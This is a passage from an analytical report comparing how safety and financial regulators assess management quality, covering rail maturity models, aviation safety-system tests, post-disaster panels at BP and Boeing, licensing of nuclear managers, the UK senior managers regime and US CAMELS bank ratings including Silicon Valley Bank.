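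HSE said the programme had led to "major safety improvements". The improvements it described were mostly in how companies worked, such as more cooperation between them, better engagement with the workforce and greater use of elected safety representatives. These may well prevent accidents, but HSE's announcement gave no figures for leaks or other events before and after the inspections. In December 2025 HSE was still reporting serious failings in how offshore workers isolate equipment, which means closing off a section of pipework before anyone opens it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) names these failures as one of the main causes of oil and gas releases. Things might have been worse without the leadership programme, but the continued failings are a reason to treat the claim of success cautiously.

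Offshore, as onshore, the judgement of leadership is advisory, but the underlying legal duties are enforceable. *Leadership matters* (Hynds, Chambers and Prout, 2021) traces the offshore duties to the 2015 safety case regulations, whose requirements for management systems are similar to those in COMAH. HSE can take enforcement action over a management failure once it leaves a record, as it did when it served a notice on Apache over unassessed maintenance.

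### Five levels of maturity on the railways

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, uses a maturity model, a scale of described levels from improvised to excellent. ORR developed it with the industry and first published it in 2011. The current version, known as RM3, is set out in ORR's *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019) and has 26 criteria in five groups:

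| Group | Number of criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, leadership and board governance | 4 | Leadership, the written safety management system |
| Organisation and communication | 7 | Allocation of responsibilities, organisational culture |
| Cooperation and competence | 2 | Worker involvement |
| Planning and risk control | 8 | Workload planning, management of assets |
| Monitoring, audit and review | 5 | Incident investigation, corrective action |

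For each criterion, ORR describes what an assessor would typically find at each level. For leadership, the descriptions are roughly as follows:

1. **Ad hoc.** There is no sign of positive safety leadership anywhere, and the company doesn't develop it.
2. **Managed.** Some managers lead well, but the company doesn't develop their skills consistently and not all of them understand its goals.
3. **Standardised.** Managers run safety by the rule book, which makes them consistent but leaves little room for flexibility or new ideas.
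4. **Predictable.** Leaders at every level act in line with the company's safety policy and are open to suggestions.
5. **Excellence.** Leaders look inside and outside the company for better ways to control risk, and share power with employees.

Suppose an inspector is assessing leadership at a train company. Over a year, the inspector interviews managers and drivers, reads board minutes, watches safety meetings and collects 12 useful pieces of evidence. One fits level 1, six fit level 2, four fit level 3 and one fits level 4. ORR tells assessors to look for the mode, the level that occurs most often, so the company would be at level 2 for leadership.

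After counting the pieces of evidence at each level, the inspector should consider, as ORR asks, whether the evidence is consistent and sufficient, and how good and recent it is. If five of the six pieces at level 2 came from one depot, the inspector would learn little from them about the other five depots. An inspector who relies on the mode can also miss the most important piece of evidence. If the level 1 evidence is that a depot manager punishes drivers for reporting faults, the inspector should follow it up however well the other depots are run.

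RM3 combines direct assessment with inference. An inspector can trace a broken rule or near miss up through the company to the decisions behind it, or start with the board and check whether its decisions take effect on the track. Culture has its own criterion, which assessors complete using what they learned about attitudes and behaviour under the other 25. ORR also developed a toolkit for inspecting culture. *An Overview of the ORR Toolkit*, published by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, describes how inspectors use observation and interviews to examine leadership, communication, employee involvement, learning and attitudes to blame.

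ORR tells users never to combine the 26 results into one overall level. This is good advice, since excellent emergency planning can't make up for poor maintenance. The levels are also an unreliable measure of change over long periods, because the 2019 edition moved some evidence up a level and some down. A company's result could therefore change even if its safety management stayed the same.

ORR wants inspectors and companies to use RM3 results to discuss what to improve, and it also uses the results to help decide where to direct its later work. It says RM3 is "not an audit or compliance tool". Companies have also adopted RM3 to assess themselves. Crossrail Learning Legacy's *Using the RM3 process at Crossrail to develop maturity and safety* describes how a new rail organisation chose it in 2015 to assess its own maturity.

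A low level therefore serves only as advice, and ORR must find a breach of safety law before it can take enforcement action. The upper levels go beyond what the law requires, so a company can comply with every rule and still be far from "excellence". This makes the model more useful to a company that wants to improve than to a regulator deciding when to intervene.

### When does an airline's safety system work?

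Aviation authorities can connect such judgements to their legal powers more directly. International standards require airlines and many other aviation organisations to have a safety management system, and the authorities check it before they issue a certificate. The *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) from SM ICG, a group of national and regional authorities, sets out four tests for each part of the system. The example here is an airline's confidential system for reporting errors and hazards.

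| Test | Meaning | What it means for confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation has documented it | There is a written process with deadlines for action |
| Suitable | It fits the organisation's size, work and risks | Everyone can use it easily, and it protects confidentiality |
| Operating | People use it and it produces something | Staff send reports, and someone analyses them and replies |
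| Effective | It achieves its purpose and improves safety | Staff trust it, and managers make better decisions because of it |

An airline might have a well-designed reporting system that only its pilots use. When an inspector asks the maintenance engineers why they never report anything, they say nobody told them they could. The system is present and may be suitable, but it isn't fully operating. If the engineers send reports and get prompt replies, but managers never change anything as a result, the system is operating without being effective.

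SM ICG advises authorities to refuse a certificate if any process is not present and suitable. Once the system has had time to settle in, a process that isn't operating should lead to a finding, which the airline has to correct. If a process is operating but ineffective, the authority should only make an observation and suggest improvements, which the airline doesn't have to adopt.

This limit is sensible because an inspector can show that nobody read a batch of reports, but it is much harder to show that reading them made flying safer. Even a large number of reports could mean either that staff trust the system or that a lot is going wrong. But the enforceable tests do not quite cover what the regulator most wants to know, since an airline could run every process on schedule and still miss a serious hazard.

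European authorities give airlines another reason to become effective. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version of the method, the *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023). An authority using it can lengthen an organisation's oversight planning cycle if every process is operating and four are effective: hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring. The organisation must also have no findings of the most serious kind on its record and have corrected other problems on time.

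An authority can withhold this reward without proving a breach, so it can act on a judgement too uncertain to support a penalty. But if it mistakenly judges an airline to be good, it reduces scrutiny of an organisation that may need more, as the NRC did when it thought well of the Cooper plant.

SM ICG recommends against turning these judgements into a score, because scores can encourage the wrong behaviour, and says that any authority that does use scores should not treat them as a pass mark. It also admits that inspectors' judgements may be subjective, and recommends assessing in teams, training on real cases and checking how consistently inspectors apply the method. EASA tells inspectors not to use its tool as a checklist, because a compliant organisation isn't necessarily safe. The approach is still spreading. CASA PNG's *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2026), which Papua New Guinea's aviation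 regulator issued in July, uses the same four tests.

### The Baker panel at BP

A routine inspection gives a regulator a few days with a company's managers, but an expert panel set up after a disaster may get more than a year. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't punish anyone for them, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up and paid for an 11-person panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker.

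The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's US refineries and the company's oversight of them. It interviewed hundreds of managers and workers, surveyed the workforce and had technical specialists review how the refineries controlled their hazards. The panel concluded that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the panel found "material deficiencies" at all five sites.

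BP's managers had worked hard to reduce personal injuries and had succeeded, but they took the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. As at Esso's Longford plant, a good injury rate hid weak control of major hazards. A better injury rate may even make things worse if directors conclude from it that they can safely cut the maintenance budget.

The panel's evidence was broader than that of an ordinary accident investigation because it covered five refineries, only one of which had just had a disaster. The panel found the same weaknesses at all five, which suggests that the causes lay in the company rather than in one site. But it didn't examine other companies' refineries, so its report can't show how much worse BP was than its competitors. The panel's members also knew about the Texas City explosion, so the report can't show whether they would have identified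 BP as dangerous beforehand.

The panel had no power to enforce its ten recommendations. One, according to CBS News, was that an independent monitor should report to BP's board for five years. BP gave the job to one of the panel's members. The CSB also called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to use new indicators. The Department of Energy (2007) recommended the lessons to its own hazardous sites.

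In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP, killing 11 people. The panel had looked only at BP's US refineries, so the accident is not a fair test of its recommendations for them. It does show that a thorough diagnosis of one part of the company did not prevent a catastrophe in another.

### The Boeing panel

The US Congress ordered a similar review of Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, convened a panel from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions to carry it out. The panel studied Boeing's safety culture and the arrangement under which some Boeing employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on more than 250 interviews and visited six Boeing sites.

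In February 2024 the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework for safety management systems, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their part in them. Some also doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. In aviation inspectors' terms, much of the system was present but not effective.

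The panel had done most of its work before a section of fuselage blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Like the Baker panel, it could only make recommendations. The FAA had more power, and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan that took account of the panel's findings and its own audit of production. It also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In April 2024 it extended the legal requirement for a safety management system to aircraft manufacturers.

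In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who certified aircraft for the FAA to approve one that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The panel had warned that people in such jobs were still open to interference. Its warning was only advice, but the FAA could seek a penalty for the alleged pressure because FAA rules protect the independence of those who certify aircraft.

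## Can a regulator test the competence of individual managers?

British inspectors question a chemical company's directors when they score its leadership, but the score is for the company. A regulator could instead test each manager, much as the NRC tests reactor operators. Anyone who operates the controls of an American reactor must pass an examination and hold a personal licence, and after Three Mile Island the agency decided to add simulator tests, according to the NRC's *Task I.A.3*. The plant manager who decides how many technicians to employ doesn't need a licence, and neither do the executives who set the plant's budget.

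### The study Congress ordered in 1980

In June 1980 Congress told the NRC to consider retesting operators every six months, with written questions and emergency exercises on a simulator. The same law, reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile, gave the agency six months to study whether it would be feasible and worthwhile to license plant managers and the senior officers responsible for running the plants.

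A year later the NRC apologised for being late. Its licensing staff had been busy with applications for plant operating licences and had found too little published research to work from. In October 1982 the NRC (1982) sent Congress two studies and its staff's recommendation against licensing managers.

Staff on one study contacted nine federal agencies and found none that licensed anyone for managerial ability. The closest parallel was the Coast Guard's licence for the master of a merchant ship. A master's job is mainly administrative and managerial, but the examinations covered subjects like marine law, seamanship and firefighting, and did not cover management. The Navy gave future captains of nuclear submarines a seven-and-a-half-hour final examination, also on technical subjects.

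A federal personnel official pointed out a possible legal obstacle. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case against an electricity company, the Supreme Court had ruled that employers cannot use a job test that disqualifies black applicants at a higher rate than white ones unless they can show that the test is related to success in the job. A licensing examination for managers might have faced the same requirement, and the NRC had no evidence of such a relationship.

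For the other study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a consulting firm held 68 interviews, 35 of them with representatives of the nuclear industry. Most interviewees opposed a legal licence. They could describe what a good plant manager needed to know, but many doubted that anyone could measure managerial ability objectively. They expected an NRC examination to concentrate on narrow technical questions, which managers could already answer. Jobs with similar titles also differed widely between utilities. Some NRC staff worried about false confidence, and about the agency's position if a manager it had approved later ran a plant badly.

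Half of the interviews were with people from the industry that the licence would have applied to, so their opposition is weak evidence. But the NRC's inspection staff had less at stake, and only a small minority of them wanted to license individual managers. All these opinions were about a test that nobody had tried.

The NRC also argued that an unlicensed manager could direct reactor operators only through a licensed supervisor. This requirement protects the control room from an unqualified order, but it does not protect against a cut in the maintenance budget. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed with his colleagues and wanted the plant manager to hold a licence, as the person with the most responsibility on the site. But the existing licence was technical, so holding one would have shown that a manager understood the reactor, not that he or she could run the organisation.

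The consultants preferred to certify each utility's programme for training managers rather than the managers themselves. They also looked at assessment centres, where trained assessors watch a manager deal with simulated problems and rate the manager's skills. Published research suggested that assessors' ratings were more consistent than the results of interviews or written tests, but the consultants found no rigorous study showing that the method identified better managers. In 1998, the NRC's staff again considered assessing managers' competency and gave it a low chance of success.

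### How a competency framework works

A competency framework sets out a role's requirements and how to tell whether someone meets them. The international standards body ISO (2015) defines a competency profile as the skills and behaviour a role needs, each at a stated level of proficiency. Requirements vary with seniority, so the Energy Institute's *Process safety competency profiles for the power generation sector* has separate profiles for six levels of power station staff.

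At the invented chemical plant with the growing backlog, a deputy was supposed to weigh the risk of each postponed maintenance task but signed the forms in batches. A framework for that job might work like this:

1. **Define the role.** The deputy decides whether a safety-critical task can wait, and what precautions to take in the meantime.
2. **List the knowledge and behaviour it needs.** The deputy must know which accident each task helps to prevent, be able to judge how a delay changes the risk, and refuse an unsafe delay even when production will suffer.
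3. **Choose the evidence.** An interview can test knowledge, and ten old requests with the outcomes removed can test judgement. To learn about behaviour, the assessor has to look at the deputy's real decisions and talk to colleagues.
4. **Set the standard.** The deputy might have to identify the hazard in all ten requests and reject the three that experienced engineers consider unsafe.
5. **Reassess.** The assessor repeats the exercise every two years, or sooner if the job or the plant changes.

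The deputy could pass the written exercise easily and still go back to signing forms in batches, because there are 180 overdue tasks and too few technicians to do them. The exercise only shows what someone can do without time pressure. The third step therefore matters most, and a framework that relies on training certificates is of little use.

A framework for the head office director who refused to replace the technicians is much harder to write. The director should "weigh safety properly against cost", but experienced people would disagree about some of the answers to any set of ten staffing requests, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same decision was prudent. An assessor can at least find out whether the director understands the plant's main hazards, so a test is better at identifying ignorant leaders than at telling good ones from mediocre ones.

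### Qualified staff, and enough of them

According to *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, checks that licensees have an effective way of assessing their staff's competence, but does not assess it directly. The requirement for suitably qualified and experienced people covers everyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, including directors who never touch the equipment.

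Inspectors sample role descriptions and assessment records to see whether they are complete and up to date. They can also walk round the plant with staff, ask them to explain their jobs and compare the answers with the written descriptions, as ONR's *Licence Condition 12* suggests. This is close to testing the individual, but its purpose is to check whether the licensee's own assessments can be trusted.

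ONR has one direct power over individuals. Licensees must formally appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise the operations that matter most to safety. If ONR considers one of them unfit and notifies the licensee, the licensee must stop that person from acting in the role. This power does not extend to a director who sets the budget.

But even a site where everyone is competent can have too few people. Each licensee therefore keeps a nuclear baseline, a record of every role that could affect nuclear safety, the competence it requires and the number of people needed. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) extends the baseline to head office and the board. The numbers should allow for leave, sickness and training. For example, if a site has enough maintenance work for 12 full-time technicians and each is available 80% of the time, it needs 15. If it employs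 only 11, it has to explain how it will stay safe while it is four technicians short and how it will fill the gap.

The licensee must also assess any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt the change. Under ONR's *Licence Condition 36*, inspectors check whether posts are filled and whether the people in them can realistically do the work. They may ask board members whether they would delay a programme that the organisation could not carry out safely.

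If the invented plant were a British nuclear site, the loss of a quarter of its technicians should appear as a shortfall against its staffing baseline, and inspectors could trace the hiring freeze to head office. A test of the plant manager's competence would miss this, because the manager was competent and had asked for more staff. But the licensee calculates its own baseline, and a company that wants to save money has a reason to set the numbers low, so inspectors need to ask how it arrived at them.

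### Named managers at airlines

European airlines must appoint an accountable manager, often the chief executive, who has the authority to make sure the airline can pay for and carry out everything the safety rules require. Because this person is responsible for safety and also controls the money, they can't blame a shortage of engineers on someone else's budget. Airlines also nominate managers, known as post-holders, for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and keeping aircraft airworthy.

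US rules set qualifications for some of these posts. At a large airline, the director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have at least three years' supervisory or managerial experience within the past six. An inspector can check both quickly, but neither shows whether the person managed well. As with the Coast Guard's ship masters, the regulator leaves the airline to judge that.

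### Approving bankers before they start

British financial regulators go further and judge senior managers before they take up their posts. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis damaged confidence in financial regulation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

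Under the regime described in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a firm must get the regulator's approval before appointing anyone to a senior management function. The regulator assesses whether the person is "fit and proper". The firm also provides a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager will be accountable for. Below that level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

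Regulators can also penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The PRA can separately fine senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 after a botched move to a new computer system locked customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed a key supplier properly.

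To reach this decision, the PRA had to show what Abarca was responsible for, what he knew and what a reasonable person in his job would have done. It didn't have to measure his general ability as a manager. Showing these things is easier than proving incompetence, but the PRA could do it only after the harm had occurred.

At the invented plant, a statement of responsibilities would identify the head-office director responsible for staffing, and investigators could ask what that director did with the two requests for more technicians.

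### Has the regime worked?

Official evaluations have relied mostly on opinions. The PRA's own 2020 evaluation drew heavily on a survey and interviews, and most firms said the regime had improved behaviour. The Treasury's 2025 consultation received 58 responses, mostly from firms and trade bodies. Respondents broadly supported individual accountability but objected to much of the administration. Firms had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary cover and small changes in reporting lines. Some carried out thousands of certification assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality.

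Firms can report how much time they spend on forms more reliably than they can judge whether the regime prevents harm. The Treasury concluded from ten years' experience that several of the statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct. However, its published response does not compare misconduct or bank failures with and without those requirements.

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden. FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) covers the first phase, which includes changes to criminal record checks, temporary appointments and statements of responsibilities. Most of these took effect on 24 April 2026. The Treasury also plans to:

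- let regulators decide that, for some senior posts, firms need only notify them of an appointment after making their own assessment
- remove the certification regime and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute, leaving regulators to write their own rules
- let firms apply for approvals with conditions or time limits, which regulators rarely impose now because the formal notices can carry a stigma
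- cut the deadline for deciding applications from three months to two.

These changes need legislation, and Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included a bill on financial services. The new deadline should make little difference, because the FCA already decided 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA 98%. But those figures measure how quickly the regulators decide, not whether they approve the right people.

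The reforms cut back prior approval, the part of the regime that most resembles a competence test, but keep managers accountable for what they do once appointed. A minority of respondents objected that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their group headquarters, and that regulators would no longer assess those candidates independently. Their concern is reasonable for the most powerful posts, where the Treasury's plan would let regulators keep prior approval. For other posts, approval is probably less useful, because an assessor can see a candidate's record and answers but not how they will behave in the new job.

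### Care or defensive paperwork?

Supporters of personal liability argue that directors take more care when they could lose money or their careers, while critics expect them to spend the time building a file to defend themselves. The complaints to the Treasury give the critics only limited support, because much of the paperwork came from rules about certificates, training and notifications, which the government can relax without reducing anyone's liability. A clearer drawback is that some people turn down the jobs. Several firms told the Treasury that the prospect of individual accountability deterred international candidates, particularly Americans.

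Some defensive paperwork might be useful in a dangerous industry. A plant manager who could be fined for neglected maintenance has a good reason to put each staffing request in writing, and a director who refuses one has to consider how the refusal will look after an accident. Inspectors could read the exchange before anything goes wrong. But the same manager has a reason to leave small leaks and near misses out of the record, because they could later be used as evidence of neglect. A safety regulator that adopted personal liability would therefore need to protect managers who report problems honestly and penalise only those who ignore or hide them.

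## What has grading management achieved in bank supervision?

American bank regulators grade a bank's management as a whole, whereas British financial regulators approve senior managers individually. The Americans were judging bank managers long before anyone regulated nuclear plants. Calomiris and Carlson, in *Monitoring and Discipline provided by Bank Examiners and the Panic of 1893*, found that examiners' subjective opinions already gave some indication of a bank's condition. In the 1960s, examiners at Citizens Trust Company of Atlanta first called its president "rather outstanding" and later only "fairly capable", according to Starling Insights, a publication on governance in finance.

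About 550 US banks failed between 2000 and 2023, so researchers can compare many grades with failures. They can't do this for ONR's reviews or the NRC's cross-cutting aspects.

### How the grade works

In 1979 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US banking regulators, adopted a common rating system. Examiners now grade six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

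- capital, the cushion that absorbs losses
- asset quality, which depends mostly on whether borrowers will repay
- management
- earnings
- liquidity, the ability to pay depositors who want their money back
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates

Each component gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The lead examiner also gives the bank an overall grade, the composite, on the same scale. The composite isn't an average of the component grades, and the 1996 version of the instructions tells examiners to give management "special consideration". Only the bank's directors and senior managers learn the grades.

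Examiners inspect most banks on site every 12 or 18 months, reading documents, checking loans and meeting managers. To grade management, they assess how well the board oversees the bank, whether managers plan for new risks, and whether controls, audits and internal information are reliable. They also consider compliance with the law, conflicts of interest, whether one person dominates the bank, who could replace its senior managers, and how managers respond to criticism from auditors and examiners.

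According to *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a bank's composite rating affects the price of its deposit insurance, its access to emergency loans from the central bank, and its permission to open branches or merge. Examiners watch a bank with a 3 or worse much more closely. They may ask its board for written commitments, and in severe cases regulators can remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance. A bank with a poor management grade can also lose its "well managed" status, which lets it expand in certain ways without asking first.

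A supervisor's opinion of a bank's management therefore has direct consequences, even without proof that the bank broke a rule. At ONR and HSE, an opinion about management doesn't have direct consequences on its own.

### Do the grades predict failure?

The largest test is *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations. The table shows how often banks held each composite grade.

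| Composite grade | All banks | Within five years of failure | Within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 (satisfactory) | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 (less than satisfactory) | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 (deficient) | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 (critically deficient) | 1% | 24% | 70% |

A model based on the grades could identify about 75% of the banks that would fail within a year, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the others. To identify almost 90%, it had to wrongly flag about 5% of the others. If 30 out of 10,000 banks were going to fail within a year, the stricter cut-off would identify 22 or 23 of them and wrongly flag up to 100 others, while the looser one would identify about 27 and wrongly flag about 500. By comparison, the NRC's counts of labelled findings missed about four-fifths of the plants that went on to decline.

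But supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, so the grade and the outcome come partly from the same people. Correia and colleagues found that these decisions are based on hard figures for the bank's equity, but that examiners influence those figures by making troubled banks recognise their losses. The NRC's Action Matrix is circular in a similar way.

The grades also did less well as an early warning. Over longer periods, simple financial measures predicted failure better than the composite grade did. In the five years before they failed, banks were rated 1 or 2 about half the time. This is disappointing for supporters of direct assessment, who expect it to reveal weak management before results get worse.

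These figures are for the composite, so they don't show what the management grade contributes. *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model* describes a statistical model of how long banks survive, in which both the composite and the component grades helped to explain the risk of failure.

Agarwal and colleagues came closer to isolating examiners' judgement. They studied 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 examiners between 1998 and early 2020. They predicted each composite grade from the bank's published figures, the state and the quarter. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted grades as the examiner's discretion, and checked whether this discretion predicted trouble.

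It is hard to test whether grades predict trouble, because a bad grade makes a bank more careful and can prevent the trouble it predicts. The researchers therefore looked at loans that the bank had made before the examination, which the new grade was unlikely to affect. These loans tended to get worse where examiners had given a bank a worse grade than expected from its figures. The actual grades also predicted problems better than a simple formula based on the figures alone.

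This is good evidence that examiners learn something from a visit that is not in the accounts. It is only indirect evidence for the management grade, because examiners can use discretion in grading any component. But management made up about 50% of the composite, compared with 17% if all six components had been weighted equally, so the management grade is probably an important part of the explanation.

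### Would another examiner give the same grade?

Only one lead examiner grades a bank at each examination, so researchers can't directly compare two examiners' grades for the same examination. Agarwal and colleagues used the fact that many banks get a different examiner each time. Within a state, tough and lenient examiners should see banks of about the same quality on average. If one examiner's grades are consistently worse than expected from the banks' figures, the examiner is probably the reason.

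A bank that would otherwise get a 2 has an estimated 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse, and an estimated 5.0% chance of getting a 1, because of who leads the examination. The grade therefore depends on the lead examiner for roughly one such bank in eleven.

When an examiner's toughness made the composite rating one point worse, the bank's capital ratio rose within a year by 24% of the typical level, and its loan growth fell sharply. A sound bank may therefore turn away good borrowers because its examiner is tough, while a weak bank with a lenient examiner carries on as before.

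Examiners who relied most on their own discretion predicted no better than the rest. A composite rating with fixed weights for the six components predicted better than the composite rating examiners gave. The researchers concluded that regulators should moderately limit discretion but not abolish it.

Examiners at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, show a similar pattern. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies that own banks. Financial data, market data and earlier ratings explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. Examiners' ratings differed more from the predicted ratings when they worked on site, mainly at privately held companies, about which outsiders know least.

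The researchers take this as a sign that examiners were using private information. That is plausible, but a face-to-face meeting can also mislead an examiner. Companies that got unexpectedly lenient ratings later had slightly more bad loans, which suggests that leniency was not usually based on private knowledge that the company was sound.

Examiners' standards also changed over time. They were most lenient during the 2008 financial crisis and strictest in 2014, then became more lenient again before several banks failed in 2023.

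### Silicon Valley Bank

One of those banks was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California, which regulators closed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". SVB's leaders had failed to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, and the Fed's supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

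The supervisors had been writing about the problem for years. The timeline draws mainly on two chapters of the Federal Reserve's review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* and *Additional Topics*.

| Date | What supervisors wrote or decided |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Graded management 2 ("satisfactory") each year |
| March 2019 | Told SVB that it still needed "significant efforts" to bring risk management up to the Fed's guidance |
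| Late 2021 | A new team recognised that governance was too weak for a bank of SVB's size and risk |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank's composite and the parent company's governance rating |
| January 2023 | Planned to downgrade the bank's grade for sensitivity to market risk |

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the August 2022 downgrade gave SVB a 3 overall because its management had a 3, although every other component still had a 2. (Correia and colleagues give the overall grade as 2, but that was out of date by the time the bank failed.) With equal weights, five 2s and a 3 average 2.17, which rounds to 2, or "satisfactory". If management counts for half, the average is 2.5, on the border of a 3. SVB got its unsatisfactory grade only because examiners gave so much weight to management.

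The management grade therefore indicated trouble about seven months before the failure, while the grade for market risk, which covers the danger from rising interest rates, did not. But supervisors had known about some of the weaknesses in 2019 and still rated management satisfactory.

The delay had several causes. A team for regional banks supervised SVB until its assets passed $100 billion, and the Fed inspector general's report (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) criticised this team for not changing its approach as the bank grew and became more complex. The new team then spent months on further examinations. JD Supra reports that when the new team downgraded SVB, it found that the board had not held managers accountable and that SVB had changed its assumptions to make its interest-rate risk look smaller. In August 2022 the supervisors told SVB that they intended to take informal enforcement action.

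The Federal Reserve acknowledged that reviewers had already criticised bank supervisors after the 2008 crisis for finding weaknesses without insisting on quick repairs. The NRC made the same mistake at Millstone and Browns Ferry. Some critics argue instead that SVB's examiners spent too much time on the bank's risk-management processes and too little on its exposure to interest rates. The bank still had a 2 for market risk when it failed, which gives this view some support.

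### The move to narrow the grade

The Fed has already revised the separate ratings it gives large banks. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of those with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Because the rating system changed, the increase is weak evidence that management improved.

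In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years, which it set out in the Federal Register (2026). Under the proposal:

- Examiners would no longer give management "special consideration" in the composite.
- They would stop considering succession, managers' response to auditors and examiners, and willingness to serve the community when they grade management.
- They would generally give management a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it created "material financial risk". Unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of the law could also justify a 3.
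- They would have to explain in writing any factor they used that was not on the published list.

The FFIEC's members had analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management influenced the composite rating more than any other component did, especially in recent years. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), wanted to shift attention from a bank's processes to risks that affect its finances. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, thought the proposal did not go far enough. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) quotes his complaint that the management grade often repeats faults examiners have already counted under other components.

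The research on examiners supports part of this case. If half of the composite depends on the most subjective component, banks have good reason to complain that luck affects their ratings, and fixed weights might help. But Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners' judgement added useful information, so the research doesn't support ignoring weak management until it creates a financial risk. The FFIEC conceded that managers might neglect practices that no longer affect their grade, and that banks might take longer to fix some problems, though it expected these drawbacks to be modest.

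Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors objected that the proposal left "material financial risk" undefined. Without a definition, examiners' disagreements might shift from the quality of management to the meaning of "material".

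SVB is a difficult case for the reformers. In its notice, the FFIEC asked whether it should be rare for management to get an unsatisfactory grade when every other component is satisfactory. SVB had that set of grades after August 2022. Market risk already had its own component, and examiners had graded it satisfactory. Supporters could still argue that examiners might have noticed SVB's exposure to interest rates sooner if they had been required to look for material financial risk.

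The proposal does little about secrecy. Some commenters wanted regulators to publish composite grades after 90 or 180 days, according to *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026). Publication would let outsiders check the grades, but a bad grade could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS. They keep the system's basic structure and focus the grades on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The FFIEC can only recommend that its members adopt them. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will keep using the old system until it adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

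### From banks to dangerous plants

A safety regulator can find out whether its inspectors agree without any data on accidents. Agarwal and colleagues detected tough and lenient bank examiners using grades, examiners' identities, some facts about each bank and a system of rotation. HSE could keep similar records when it scores the leaders of chemical companies, but its first round of inspections was so small that it would learn more quickly by asking two teams to score the same company separately.

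The predictive record is harder to apply to safety regulation. Banks usually decline in ways that show up in their accounts, and they fail far more often than reactors have serious accidents. Working on site made the most difference at privately held companies, about which outsiders had little information. An inspector's judgement might therefore be worth even more at a chemical plant, whose records can reveal little about the risk of an explosion. But the regulator would find it harder to tell whether that judgement was right.

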